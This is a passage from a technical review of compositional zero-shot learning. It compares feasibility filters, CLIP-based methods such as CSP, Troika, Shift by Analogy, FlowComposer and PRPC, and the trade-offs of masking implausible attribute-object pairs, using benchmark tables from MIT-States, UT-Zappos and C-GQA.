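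Without examples, the language model did worse than GloVe on the two large datasets. Its advantage there depends on the seen pairs, so FLM uses both inside and outside knowledge. Related examples mattered more than the number of examples. On MIT-States, five related pairs did better than random sets of up to 200. Adding more related pairs usually helped, but on C-GQA performance fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Presenting the examples as answered questions did badly on the large datasets because every answer was "Yes", which biased the model towards answering "Yes" to everything.

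The wording also affects accuracy. Kim and colleagues tried four instructions, four introductions to the list and four questions, and chose the combination and threshold that gave the best unseen accuracy on validation images. On MIT-States, the harmonic mean with CSP varied from 15.5% to 18.1% across a range of wordings. Most wordings beat GloVe's 16.4%, but the gap between the best and worst wordings was larger than the gap between GloVe and the final version of FLM, which reached 17.4%.

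### How well the filters sort pairs

As a direct test of the scores, Kim and colleagues counted how many unseen pairs with images each filter kept, and how many pairs without images it rejected:

| | MIT-States: kept | MIT-States: rejected | UT-Zappos: kept | UT-Zappos: rejected | C-GQA: kept | C-GQA: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 51.7% | 93.2% | 78.8% | 38.2% | 40.0% | 98.5% |
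| ConceptNet | 52.0% | 92.5% | 100% | 13.2% | 26.3% | 91.7% |
| FLM | 64.7% | 86.1% | 93.9% | 46.1% | 70.9% | 89.2% |

FLM has the best average of the two rates on every dataset, but on MIT-States and C-GQA it is also the most lenient. MIT-States has 700 unseen pairs with images and 26,213 without, which act as distractors. GloVe keeps about 360 of the pairs with images and 1,780 distractors, while FLM keeps about 450 and 3,640. FLM therefore keeps about 90 more pairs with images, but also about 1,860 more distractors. On C-GQA, it keeps about 600 more pairs with images and roughly 25,000 more distractors.

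These rates probably slightly overstate how well all three filters perform, because the unseen pairs counted include the validation pairs used to choose the thresholds.

The filters can be erratic on individual pairs. ConceptNet and GloVe reject "small dog", which FLM keeps. FLM rejects "eroded granite" in MIT-States and "brown cake" in C-GQA, though ConceptNet and GloVe accept both pairs.

### Whether better filtering improves recognition

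Accepting more distractors to get more right answers is usually worthwhile. The next table gives open-world AUC for three image-text models: plain CLIP, CSP, and CoOp, which learns the general wording of CLIP's prompt.

| Dataset | Model | GloVe | ConceptNet | FLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | CLIP | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.38 |
| | CoOp | 4.78 | 4.36 | 5.40 |
| | CSP | 5.12 | 4.74 | 5.76 |
| UT-Zappos | CLIP | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.94 |
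| | CoOp | 18.1 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| | CSP | 22.6 | 26.9 | 30.0 |
| C-GQA | CLIP | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| | CoOp | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| | CSP | 1.09 | 0.34 | 1.13 |

Replacing GloVe with FLM raises CSP's AUC on MIT-States from 5.12 to 5.76. The gain is convincing because the standard deviation over five training runs was about 0.2 in both cases.

Kim and colleagues write that FLM gives the best results on all metrics and datasets, but their table shows exceptions on C-GQA. With plain CLIP, GloVe has the higher AUC (0.20 against 0.16) and unseen accuracy (3.9% against 2.6%), although FLM has the better harmonic mean. With CSP, the two differ by no more than the variation between runs. The longer list of candidates is a likely reason, since plain CLIP is the weakest of the three models on C-GQA and so the least able to handle thousands of extra distractors.

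ConceptNet does worse than GloVe on both large datasets here, although Karthik and colleagues found ConceptNet better. They compared the attribute's GloVe vector directly with the object's, while Kim and colleagues used the two-sided score, which also draws on the seen pairs. As with FLM's examples, adding the seen pairs seems to make a general knowledge source much more useful for these benchmarks.

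The language models in these experiments date from 2022 and 2023. Besides Vicuna, Kim and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM-2 and Claude-2 on MIT-States and UT-Zappos. They could get only answers, without logits, from the last four. ChatGPT did best of those four, and often better than Vicuna with logits. They speculate that more advanced models with accessible logits would do better. Current models know far more about unusual objects, but GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT despite being more advanced, so a more capable model won't necessarily estimate feasibility better.

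Newer work also uses language models without a separate filter. *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, to name the pair without a list of candidates. The paper argues that a long list of short, similar labels dilutes the model's attention, so that it relies on rough meaning instead of comparing the labels one by one. Without a separate filter, any preference for plausible pairs has to come from the multimodal model itself.

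### LOGICZSL: knowledge as a training constraint

Outside knowledge can also be used in training, much as CompCos uses knowledge from the seen pairs to set its margins. In *LOGICZSL*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use large language models to obtain relations between attributes, objects and pairs, write these relations as logic rules, and add a loss for breaking them. These losses can be added to those of an existing method, and no candidate pair has to be deleted.

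The rules are in first-order logic, which makes statements about all members of a set. An invented example is

for all images x: dog(x) ⇒ animal(x)

A classifier gives probabilities instead of true or false, so the rule needs a numerical form. One simple choice is the penalty p(dog) · (1 − p(animal)). If a network gives a photograph 0.8 for "dog" and 0.3 for "animal", the penalty is 0.56. If it raises "animal" to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.08. Training on such a loss pushes the network towards answers consistent with one another, even when the image is labelled only "dog".

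Wu and colleagues added their rules to CSP and to Troika, a later method based on CLIP. These are the closed-world results:

| AUC | C-GQA, without rules | C-GQA, with rules | MIT-States, without rules | MIT-States, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 6.2 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Troika | 12.4 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

The rules fall into three groups, and versions with only some of them got most of the gain on C-GQA. With Troika, those versions had AUCs between 14.2 and 15.1. The rules increased training time and memory by only about 5%. They also helped slightly when a model trained on photographs of shoes had to recognise sketches of them, raising unseen accuracy from 32.5% to 33.2%.

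In the closed world, the candidate list already leaves out nearly all implausible pairs, such as "ripe dog", so these gains can't come mainly from ruling them out. LOGICZSL's rules more likely improve the embeddings of the attributes and objects themselves, which a mask can't do.

Outside knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty of the open world, though. According to *Semantically Guided Dynamic Visual Prototype Refinement for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, LOGICZSL's AUC falls from 23.4 to 8.7 on MIT-States when all pairs become candidates, and from 15.3 to 3.4 on C-GQA. Its best unseen accuracy on C-GQA drops from 39.4% to 9.3%.

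## What pretrained image-text models change

CLIP can name attribute-object pairs without training on a benchmark. On MIT-States, plain CLIP has a closed-world AUC of 11.0, while the graph method CGE reached 6.5 after full training on the dataset. Plain CLIP is much weaker than methods trained for the task on UT-Zappos and C-GQA, where Liu and colleagues list its AUC as 5.0 and 1.4, compared with 33.1 and 3.3 for CANet.

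CLIP may do well on MIT-States partly because its training data included many of the pairs. Isola and colleagues built the dataset from web text and image searches, and CLIP learned from web images and their captions, which probably contained many of the same phrases. Captions that describe a shoe as "hair calf", one of the materials in UT-Zappos, are probably much rarer.

### Is an unseen pair still unseen?

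OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check which pairs it contains, but LAION-400M is an open collection of about the same size. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M and found most combinations missing, so pretraining on web data covers the common pairs but not most of the possible ones. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among those that rarely or never appear.

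Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, tested CLIP on pairs that it had almost certainly not seen. They built a dataset called ImageNet-AO (for attribute and object) in four steps:

1. They combined 140 adjectives with the 1,000 object names of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and had an image generator draw all 140,000 pairs.
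2. People checked every picture and discarded it if the object or the attribute wasn't clear.
3. The researchers searched the captions of four large collections used to train open versions of CLIP. They removed a pair if both words occurred in the same caption, even when the adjective described something else.
4. They searched the same collections for similar images and removed any picture with a close match.

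This left about 23,000 pairs and 60,000 pictures. The models had to choose among about 21,000 pairs, so random guessing would almost never be right. Abbasi and colleagues plot accuracies from roughly 40% to 75%, depending on the model. The same models recognise roughly 60% to 85% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, where they have to name only the object. CLIP can clearly combine an attribute and an object that didn't appear together in its training data.

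The test is easier than it looks in two ways. It used only pictures that a generator could draw and people could recognise, which removes the ambiguous cases that make MIT-States hard. All the candidates were also unusual pairs, so the models never had to rank an unusual pair above a familiar one, which is where most methods in this field fail. Some pairs may also not have been new to every model, because the search didn't cover OpenAI's private data or WebLI, the collection used to train a CLIP variant called SigLIP.

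More training data usually helped, but not always. A CLIP model trained on a filtered version of the CommonPool collection did better than one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images. Among the SigLIP models, those that were better on ImageNet tended to be slightly worse on ImageNet-AO.

Results on an earlier version of the dataset, with 30 adjectives and about 12,000 pairs, suggest that the variety of pairings in the training data matters. In *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP*, Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues (2024) measured how well the attribute in a caption predicts the object. The link was weakest in LAION-400M, stronger in CC12M and strongest in YFCC15M. Models trained on LAION-400M did far better on unusual pairs than those trained on CC12M, which did better than those trained on YFCC15M, even though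 YFCC15M is larger than CC12M. This fits the idea that a strong link between attribute and object teaches shortcuts, but three collections are too few to establish it, since they differ in many other ways.

*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* reports that, on a synthetic test, all nine versions of CLIP tested were most accurate on captions with only seen attribute-object pairs, less accurate when some pairs were unseen, and least accurate when all were unseen. The paper also examined a popular benchmark in which a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It found that 79.8% of the correct captions, but only 41.8% of the swapped ones, had pairs that also occur in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that stands in for the models' training data. A model that chose the caption with more familiar pairs would therefore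 do fairly well on this benchmark.

### How many pairings does training need?

Researchers can't control CLIP's training data, so Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on simple images. They used two concepts at a time, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, and included every value in k training combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, a network is trained on 8 of the 16 combinations and tested on the other 8.

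With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on seen combinations but much worse on unseen ones. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy in recognising the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one concept. It fell by only 3% for orientation in one set of shapes and by 17% for object colour in another. As in the experiments on video, the networks seem to have learned one concept properly and used it to guess the other.

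With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% below accuracy on seen ones. These experiments used k = 1, meaning that each colour appeared with only one shape, so the network could not learn from any number of such images whether to use colour or shape.

Adding new combinations did help:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of simple classifiers on the network's features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
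|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

The classifiers in the middle column learned from examples of every combination, so they show whether the features contain the information. The features do contain it by about 25% coverage, but the network's own predictions still fail on many unseen combinations. The features become close to a sum of one vector per concept only at high coverage.

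Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the features are exactly such a sum, with independent vectors, two combinations per value are enough to recognise all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. The analogy rule helps explain why, because if the seen combinations link all the values into one chain, adding and subtracting their features gives the features of every missing combination.

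This explains why CLIP's features matter so much for the standard benchmarks. The training pairs of MIT-States cover only 4.5% of the possible pairs, so a network trained from scratch would fall in the worst row of the table. But each attribute and each object appears in several training pairs on average, which would be more than enough if the features were perfectly additive.

CLIP's features fall short of this. Uselis and colleagues estimated one vector per concept value from two combinations each, and in every dataset the best pretrained model passed 90% on at least one concept. CLIP was best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but neither was perfect. Results also kept improving as a classifier on top of the pretrained models was trained on more combinations.

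Training on a style with only some classes can even make recognition worse. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on collections with controlled mixtures of image styles and object classes. The models were sometimes worse at recognising a class in a style that appeared in training only with other classes than in a style that didn't appear at all. If all the sketches in a collection show animals, a model may learn to classify any sketch as an animal.

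### Soft prompts and three-path matching

CSP (compositional soft prompting), by Nayak and colleagues, was the first widely used way of adapting CLIP to this task. It leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains only the vectors for the attribute and object words in "a photo of [attribute] [object]". Training on "old dog" and "wet car" adjusts the vectors for all four words. To score "wet dog", CSP puts the learned vectors for "wet" and "dog" into the template. Each word has one vector, but the text encoder processes the words together, so "wet" can affect the encodings of "wet dog" and "wet car" differently.

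The rest of the prompt is the same for every photograph. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025) see this as a weakness. In *Visual Adaptive Prompting for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, they use a small network to adjust the opening words of the prompt according to the image.

Troika, from 2024, matches an image in three ways. It extracts separate features for the attribute, the object and the whole pair, and compares each with its own prompt. It then adds the whole-pair probability to the product of the other two:

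score = p(pair | x) + p(a | x) · p(o | x)

This combines whole-pair scoring with separate scoring, and many later methods build on it. The closed-world figures below come from Liu and colleagues, whose own method, Shift by Analogy, is in the last row:

| | MIT-States S | MIT-States U | MIT-States AUC | C-GQA S | C-GQA U | C-GQA AUC | UT-Zappos S | UT-Zappos U | UT-Zappos AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
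| Plain CLIP | 30.2 | 46.0 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| CSP | 46.6 | 49.9 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 6.2 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 33.0 |
| Troika | 49.0 | 53.0 | 22.1 | 41.0 | 35.7 | 12.4 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 41.7 |
| Shift by Analogy | 51.4 | 55.4 | 24.3 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 17.3 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 45.5 |

On MIT-States, CSP raised the best seen accuracy by 16 points but the best unseen accuracy by only 4. On C-GQA, the gains were 21 and 2 points. Most of what CSP learned there was about the seen pairs, and CLIP could already rank the unseen ones almost as well without CSP. On UT-Zappos, however, unseen accuracy rose by 17 points, probably because CLIP needed to learn what the shoe materials look like.

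Further training can also make CLIP lose some of what it learned in pretraining. According to *FlowComposer*, Troika's accuracy on seen pairs keeps rising during training while its accuracy on unseen pairs steadily falls.

### Shift by Analogy, step by step

In CLIP's vector space, the embedding of a pair's name is often some distance from the embeddings of its photographs. Shift by Analogy estimates this distance for pairs without photographs and moves the name towards where the photographs should be. For the unseen pair "sliced bread", it works like this:

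1. **Residuals.** For every seen pair, the method averages the image features of its training photographs to get a visual centre. It subtracts the text feature of the pair's name. The result, r, is the step from the name to the photographs.
2. **Analogies.** It estimates the missing step by the analogy rule, as r(sliced tomato) − r(fresh tomato) + r(fresh bread), and averages over all legal analogies. An analogy is legal if all three pairs are seen and none of them is the target.
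3. **First reference.** It adds the averaged step to the text feature of "sliced bread". A small trained network corrects the result, which then serves as a stand-in for the average photograph of sliced bread.
4. **Second reference.** A separate branch uses only other states of the same object, such as fresh, burnt and frozen bread. It takes a weighted average of their steps, with more weight on states whose names are closer to "sliced bread", adds it to the text feature and applies the same correction network.
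5. **Score.** The program compares the photograph with the name, both references, the attribute and the object.

In MIT-States, 17 of the 400 unseen test pairs have no legal analogy, so the same-object reference replaces the missing one. Every unseen pair in the three datasets shares its object with at least one seen pair.

Leaving out a constant factor, the score for a photograph is

cos(image, name) + λ · [g · cos(image, reference 1) + (1 − g) · cos(image, reference 2) + cos(image, attribute) + cos(image, object)]

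The number g, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on the photograph and sets how much each reference counts. A small network adjusts the image features before every comparison inside the brackets. The weight λ is 0.1 on MIT-States and C-GQA and 0.445 on UT-Zappos.

Liu and colleagues keep CLIP's original weights fixed but add small trainable modules, called adapters, to every layer of both encoders and train them together with the rest of the method.

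### Closer to the photographs, but hardly more accurate

On MIT-States, the references built by analogy are much closer than the names to the true visual centres of the unseen pairs, with an average cosine of 0.5395 against 0.2944. Yet removing the analogy branch lowers the AUC only from 24.3 to 24.2:

| Version, on MIT-States | HM | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Without analogies | 40.9 | 24.2 |
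| Without the same-object branch | 40.8 | 23.9 |
| References weighted equally for every photograph | 41.1 | 24.2 |
| Without separate training on attributes and objects | 40.7 | 23.9 |
| All residuals set to zero | 40.9 | 24.2 |

The last row counts most against the idea behind the method. It keeps the correction network but removes all the measured steps from names to photographs, and the AUC falls by less than 0.05 before rounding. Liu and colleagues take this row as confirmation that the residuals carry a real signal, but the difference is far too small to show that. They trained with a single random seed, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments the AUC of CSP on this dataset varied by about 0.2 from run to run.

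The two findings are compatible because a classifier depends on the differences between candidates' scores. CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of its embedding space. Moving every name towards the images raises its similarity to both the right and the wrong photographs. If "sliced bread" and "fresh bread" both gain 0.25 in similarity to a photograph, their order stays the same.

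Liu and colleagues also measured the gap between the right reference and the best wrong one, which is what matters here. On MIT-States, the same-object branch raised this gap by 0.0025 on average, about 1% of the rise in cosine to the visual centre. On UT-Zappos, the analogies raised it by 0.0055, again about 1%. The analogies still helped on UT-Zappos, where the program got 28.6% of photographs of unseen pairs right using only the analogy references, against 24.2% with names. But the improvement is much smaller than the rise in cosine from 0.29 to 0.54 suggests.

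The results for the three datasets point the same way. Cosine to the visual centre rose by 0.576 on UT-Zappos, 0.245 on MIT-States and only 0.016 on C-GQA. Yet C-GQA is where the method had its largest lead in unseen accuracy over the methods in its main comparison, 3.4 points, against 1.5 on each of the others. (The centres in C-GQA are unreliable, since only 12 of its 923 unseen pairs have five or more test images.)

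The small weight λ reduces the effect further. Suppose two candidates' names have cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 with a photograph, their references have similarities of 0.50 and 0.55, and everything else is equal. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.350 and 0.345, so the first candidate still ranks higher. With λ = 0.445, they are 0.523 and 0.535, so the second ranks higher. The branches also overlap. Without the analogies, the same-object references remain, and they are slightly closer to the photographs than the analogies are.

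Most of the method's accuracy must therefore come from parts that every version in the table shares, such as the adapted encoders and direct matching with names. Liu and colleagues trained the adapted encoders alone as a baseline but show only example predictions from it, so the table doesn't show how much the references add in total.

The size of the method's lead depends on whose figures one uses for its rivals. Liu and colleagues re-ran several recent methods and mostly got lower scores than the published ones, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, collected:

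| Closed-world AUC | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowComposer, published | 23.5 | 46.8 | 15.9 |
| FlowComposer, re-run | 21.7 | 36.7 | 14.9 |
| ClusPro, published | 23.8 | 46.6 | 14.9 |
| ClusPro, re-run | 21.1 | 45.3 | 15.5 |
| Shift by Analogy | 24.3 | 45.5 | 17.3 |

ClusPro uses clustered prototypes. Compared with the published figures, Shift by Analogy is half a point ahead on MIT-States, behind on UT-Zappos and clearly ahead only on C-GQA. PRISM reports 53.7 on UT-Zappos, but unlike the other methods, it keeps adjusting to the unlabelled test images as they arrive.

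### FlowComposer: moving images towards names

FlowComposer works in the opposite direction and moves the image towards the name. It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation in which a network learns the direction and speed that carry a point from one place to another. One network learns to move image features towards the name of the attribute, and another towards the name of the object. A third, the Composer, decides how much of each movement to use for the pair:

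v(pair) = α · d(attribute) + β · d(object)

Here d is a direction of length 1, and the Composer predicts the numbers α and β for each photograph. If the attribute direction is (1, 0), the object direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the pair's name lies (0.5, 0.4) away, the right values are α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. Both methods build a pair's movement from parts learned from other pairs. FlowComposer can vary the mixture from one photograph to the next, but it can't move in a direction that isn't a combination of the two parts.

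Adding FlowComposer to Troika raised the closed-world AUC from 22.1 to 23.5 on MIT-States, from 41.8 to 46.8 on UT-Zappos and from 12.5 to 15.9 on C-GQA. A network of the same size without flow matching reached only 22.5, 42.8 and 12.9, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.

The most informative experiment replaced the separate attribute and object flows with a single flow trained on whole pairs:

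| | MIT-States S | MIT-States U | UT-Zappos S | UT-Zappos U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troika | 49.3 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| One flow for whole pairs | 50.9 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 60.1 |
| FlowComposer | 51.5 | 53.2 | 71.1 | 74.9 |

The whole-pair flow beat Troika on seen pairs but did much worse on unseen ones. This is good evidence that joint scoring memorises the seen pairs, as long suspected, and shows that starting from CLIP doesn't prevent this. However, FlowComposer raised unseen accuracy by only 0.7 points on MIT-States and 1.5 on UT-Zappos. On these datasets it mostly improved recognition of seen pairs without the usual loss on unseen ones.

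*DIFFCZSL* tries to fill gaps in CLIP's pretraining by pulling CLIP's features towards those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, during training. This raised Troika's AUC on UT-Zappos from 41.7 to 46.2, while doing the same with DINOv3, an encoder trained without text, gave 42.5. The paper concludes that image generators contain useful information about how attributes and objects combine. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Stable Diffusion received the correct pair as text along with each training image, while DINOv3 received only the image.

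### PRPC: correcting the object and the attribute in turn

A multimodal language model can write its answer in words and revise it along the way. *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, from July 2026, turns this into a method called PRPC, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The model goes through five steps for each photograph:

1. It names the object.
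2. It names the attribute, taking that object as given.
3. It reconsiders the object in the light of the attribute.
4. It reconsiders the attribute in the light of the revised object.
5. It states the pair.

Steps 3 and 4 let the model recover from a wrong object in step 1, which ordinary scoring in sequence can't do.

Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o receives each training photograph with its correct label and writes out the five steps, and Qwen learns to imitate them. In the second, Qwen produces several answers per photograph, and reinforcement learning favours those that match the label, with the highest rewards for the later steps. As a side effect of the first stage, Qwen learns partly to justify answers and not only to find them. In one example, it describes a building's attribute with the words "as the label specifies it is 'ancient'", although it has no label at test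 time.

To test the correction steps, the researchers put a wrong object into the question, chosen at random from those most similar to the right pair. The third dataset here, VAW-CZSL, contains everyday photographs with a large number of attributes. Each cell has the accuracy without the wrong hint, then with it:

| | MIT-States | C-GQA | VAW-CZSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, after step 1 | 35.1% / 28.4% | 47.9% / 41.3% | 39.3% / 32.2% |
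| Object, after step 5 | 41.0% / 35.9% | 50.2% / 47.8% | 40.2% / 37.3% |
| Whole pair | 12.7% / 11.0% | 24.5% / 22.4% | 6.1% / 5.9% |

The model often predicted the correct object at step 1 despite the wrong hint, since its accuracy would otherwise have been zero. The hint lowered object accuracy by about 7 points at that step. By the end, the loss had shrunk to 2.4 points on C-GQA and 2.9 on VAW-CZSL, so the later steps reversed more than half of it. On MIT-States the loss was still 5.1 points. Object accuracy on that dataset rose between steps 1 and 5 with or without the hint, so only a small part of the improvement was recovery from the planted error.

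Step 3 depends partly on which objects usually have the attribute. According to the paper, this rules out implausible candidates, so the step contains its own feasibility prior.

To compare PRPC with ordinary methods, the researchers had each language model describe the photograph in a short phrase. CLIP's text encoder then found the closest candidate pair:

| | MIT-States AUC | MIT-States HM | C-GQA AUC | C-GQA HM | VAW-CZSL AUC | VAW-CZSL HM |
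|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 11.0 | 26.1 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen without PRPC | 10.9 | 26.1 | 5.2 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| PRPC | 11.5 | 29.2 | 7.3 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 9.3 |

The paper also lists seen and unseen accuracies, but these aren't comparable between rows. CLIP's are the maxima from the full bias sweep, while PRPC's must be accuracies at a single bias. On MIT-States, PRPC's are 27.9% and 30.7%, whose product is 8.6%. An AUC can't exceed the product of the maximum seen and unseen accuracies, and PRPC's reported AUC is higher than 8.6%.

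PRPC improves on Qwen everywhere, but plain CLIP is a weak baseline because, unlike PRPC, it was not trained on the benchmark. CSP, which trains only word vectors, has an AUC of 19.4 on MIT-States, far above PRPC's 11.5, although PRPC is slightly ahead on C-GQA. The correction steps (3 to 5) add little. In versions with only the first stage of training, adding them raised the AUC on MIT-States from 10.9 to 11.5 but lowered the harmonic mean from 26.7 to 26.4. On C-GQA, the AUC stayed at 6.2 and the harmonic mean rose from 20.8 to 21.9.

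Part of the gap between PRPC and CLIP-based methods may come from generating the answer as free text. A model that does this can output "wet basement" when the label is "damp basement". CLIP's text encoder then has to match the output to the correct label, even though both phrases fit the photograph equally well.

Qwen3-VL-8B has about 8 billion parameters and is far less capable than the strongest systems of 2026, so we can't infer from these results how well those systems would recognise an unusual pair. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some newer models still struggle to combine concepts. SigLIP 2 and Qwen3 scored 12 to 16 points higher when tested on objects and relations separately than when they had to get both right together. However, that test covers relations between objects, and a model might handle those badly and still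 recognise a melted apple.

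## When a feasibility prior removes the right answer

A mask deletes pairs before the program processes any photograph. If it deletes "small dog", the program will get every photograph of a small dog wrong, however clear the picture is, and no calibration bias can restore the answer. Accuracy on unseen pairs therefore can't exceed the share of unseen-pair photographs whose right answer the mask keeps.

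On MIT-States, FLM, the language-model filter of Kim and colleagues, keeps 64.7% of the unseen pairs that have images. If every pair has the same number of images, unseen accuracy can't exceed 64.7%, even if the model recognises every attribute and object correctly. With the GloVe filter, the same limit is 51.7% on MIT-States and 40.0% on C-GQA.

The ceilings may be lower if we count photographs instead of pairs, because the filters also delete common pairs. Kim and colleagues list twelve of the most common unseen pairs in the test sets of MIT-States and C-GQA. GloVe deletes eight of them, including "rusty truck", "folded book" and "yellow leaf". ConceptNet deletes five and FLM three, and all three filters delete "thick ring".

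### Lost answers and leftover distractors

Programs are still far below these ceilings. With the FLM mask, CSP recognises only 16.6% of photographs of unseen pairs in MIT-States. The deleted pairs matter anyway, because unseen accuracy is a product:

unseen accuracy = share of right pairs kept × accuracy on photographs of kept pairs

A stricter mask keeps fewer correct pairs, but it also leaves fewer distractors, which usually raises accuracy on the correct pairs that remain. On MIT-States, GloVe leaves about half as many distractors as FLM. On C-GQA, GloVe leaves about 4,060 of the 270,807 unseen pairs without images, and FLM leaves about 29,200.

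The table below shows both effects for CSP. The last column is unseen accuracy divided by the share of right pairs kept. This calculation again assumes that every pair has the same number of images.

| Dataset and mask | Right pairs kept | Distractors left | Unseen accuracy | Accuracy on kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, GloVe | 362 of 700 | 1,780 | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MIT-States, FLM | 453 of 700 | 3,640 | 16.6% | 25.7% |
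| C-GQA, GloVe | 785 of 1,963 | 4,060 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| C-GQA, FLM | 1,392 of 1,963 | 29,200 | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| UT-Zappos, GloVe | 26 of 33 | 47 | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| UT-Zappos, ConceptNet | 33 of 33 | 66 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| UT-Zappos, FLM | 31 of 33 | 41 | 56.7% | 60.4% |

On MIT-States, FLM keeps a quarter more right pairs than GloVe, and accuracy on the kept pairs is only 11% lower, so FLM gives higher unseen accuracy. On C-GQA, FLM keeps 77% more right pairs but also seven times as many distractors, and accuracy on the kept pairs is 44% lower, which cancels the gain. With plain CLIP, a weaker recogniser, accuracy on the kept pairs drops from 9.8% with GloVe to 3.7% with FLM, so FLM gives lower unseen accuracy even though it sorts pairs better.

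The right pairs that FLM keeps and GloVe deletes may be harder to recognise, which would lower the average in the last column even without the extra distractors.

The opposite happens on UT-Zappos. ConceptNet leaves in 19 more distractors than GloVe, but it deletes no right pairs, while GloVe deletes seven. CSP's unseen accuracy is 8 points higher with ConceptNet. When the list of candidate pairs is short and the model recognises most images, deleting a right pair lowers accuracy more than leaving in a few wrong ones.

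The best threshold therefore depends on both the recogniser and the feasibility scores. A more accurate recogniser mislabels fewer photographs as distractors, so it should use a more lenient mask. A threshold that suited an older recogniser may be too strict for its successor.

### A pair that is rare but real

Most unseen pairs in the benchmarks are ordinary things, like small dogs, that researchers left out of the training set. Pairs that are rare in the world are a harder test of a prior. The survey *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* gives "hairy tomato" as an example of an infeasible pair, although wild tomatoes with hairy fruit exist.

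Suppose photographs of ripe tomatoes are 1,000 times as common as photographs of hairy ones. A close-up shows fine hairs on the skin, which favours "hairy tomato" over "ripe tomato" by 10,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "hairy tomato" are 10,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 to 1, so a program with a soft prior gives the right answer a probability of 91%. A mask that deletes the pair sets its prior to zero, so its probability stays at zero however strong the evidence is.

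Whether this is worth having depends on how reliable the evidence is. Take a million photographs of ripe tomatoes and a thousand of hairy ones, and suppose that every hairy tomato produces evidence of this strength:

- **The mask** gets all 1,000 hairy tomatoes wrong.
- **A soft prior with accurate evidence** gets them all right. Evidence that is really worth 10,000 to 1 appears in only one ripe tomato in 10,000, so the program makes about 100 errors.
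- **A soft prior with an overconfident classifier** can do far worse than the mask. If the classifier reports 10,000 to 1 when the evidence is worth only 100 to 1, it will mistake one ripe tomato in 100 for a hairy one, which makes 10,000 errors.

Small error rates also add up over a long list. If each of 26,000 distractors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly ranking first for a given photograph, the classifier would get about a quarter of all photographs wrong.

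The errors may not be equally serious, however. In a collection of holiday pictures, it hardly matters if a hairy tomato is labelled "ripe tomato". A botanist searching a seed bank's photographs for unusual specimens might gladly dismiss ten false alarms to find one real example. Hairy tomatoes would also be much more common there than on the web, so a prior based on web text would be wrong. Strong evidence could still outweigh that prior if it were soft, but not if it were applied as a mask.

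### The case for masks

One argument for masks is that a shorter list is faster to search. This matters for methods that run a network on every combination of image and pair, and for language models that take the list as input. It matters much less for methods that embed each name once and store the result. Liu and colleagues needed 4.0 seconds to encode the 6,515 closed-world candidates of C-GQA. At that rate, encoding all 278,362 possible pairs would take under three minutes. Each new photograph then takes about 12 milliseconds to encode, plus a quick comparison with the stored vectors.

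A better argument for a mask is that it is simpler and often gives the same result as a soft prior, because the image evidence is weak. When the leading candidates differ by only a few hundredths in cosine similarity, a soft prior of 1 to 1,000 excludes the hairy tomato as surely as a mask does. This argument weakens as image encoders improve.

Deleting a rare pair affects few images. If one tomato in a thousand is hairy, deleting "hairy tomato" causes errors on at most 0.1% of tomato photographs. But real masks also delete common pairs, such as "rusty truck" and "yellow leaf". CompCos ranks "cloudy gemstone" among the five least feasible unseen pairs in MIT-States, although cloudy stones are common in jewellery.

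### Wrong labels in MIT-States

All these gains and losses depend on the benchmark's labels, which are often unreliable. In 2020 Atzmon and colleagues checked 500 images from MIT-States, each from a different attribute-object pair. They showed each image and the name of its object to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked for the best and second-best attribute.

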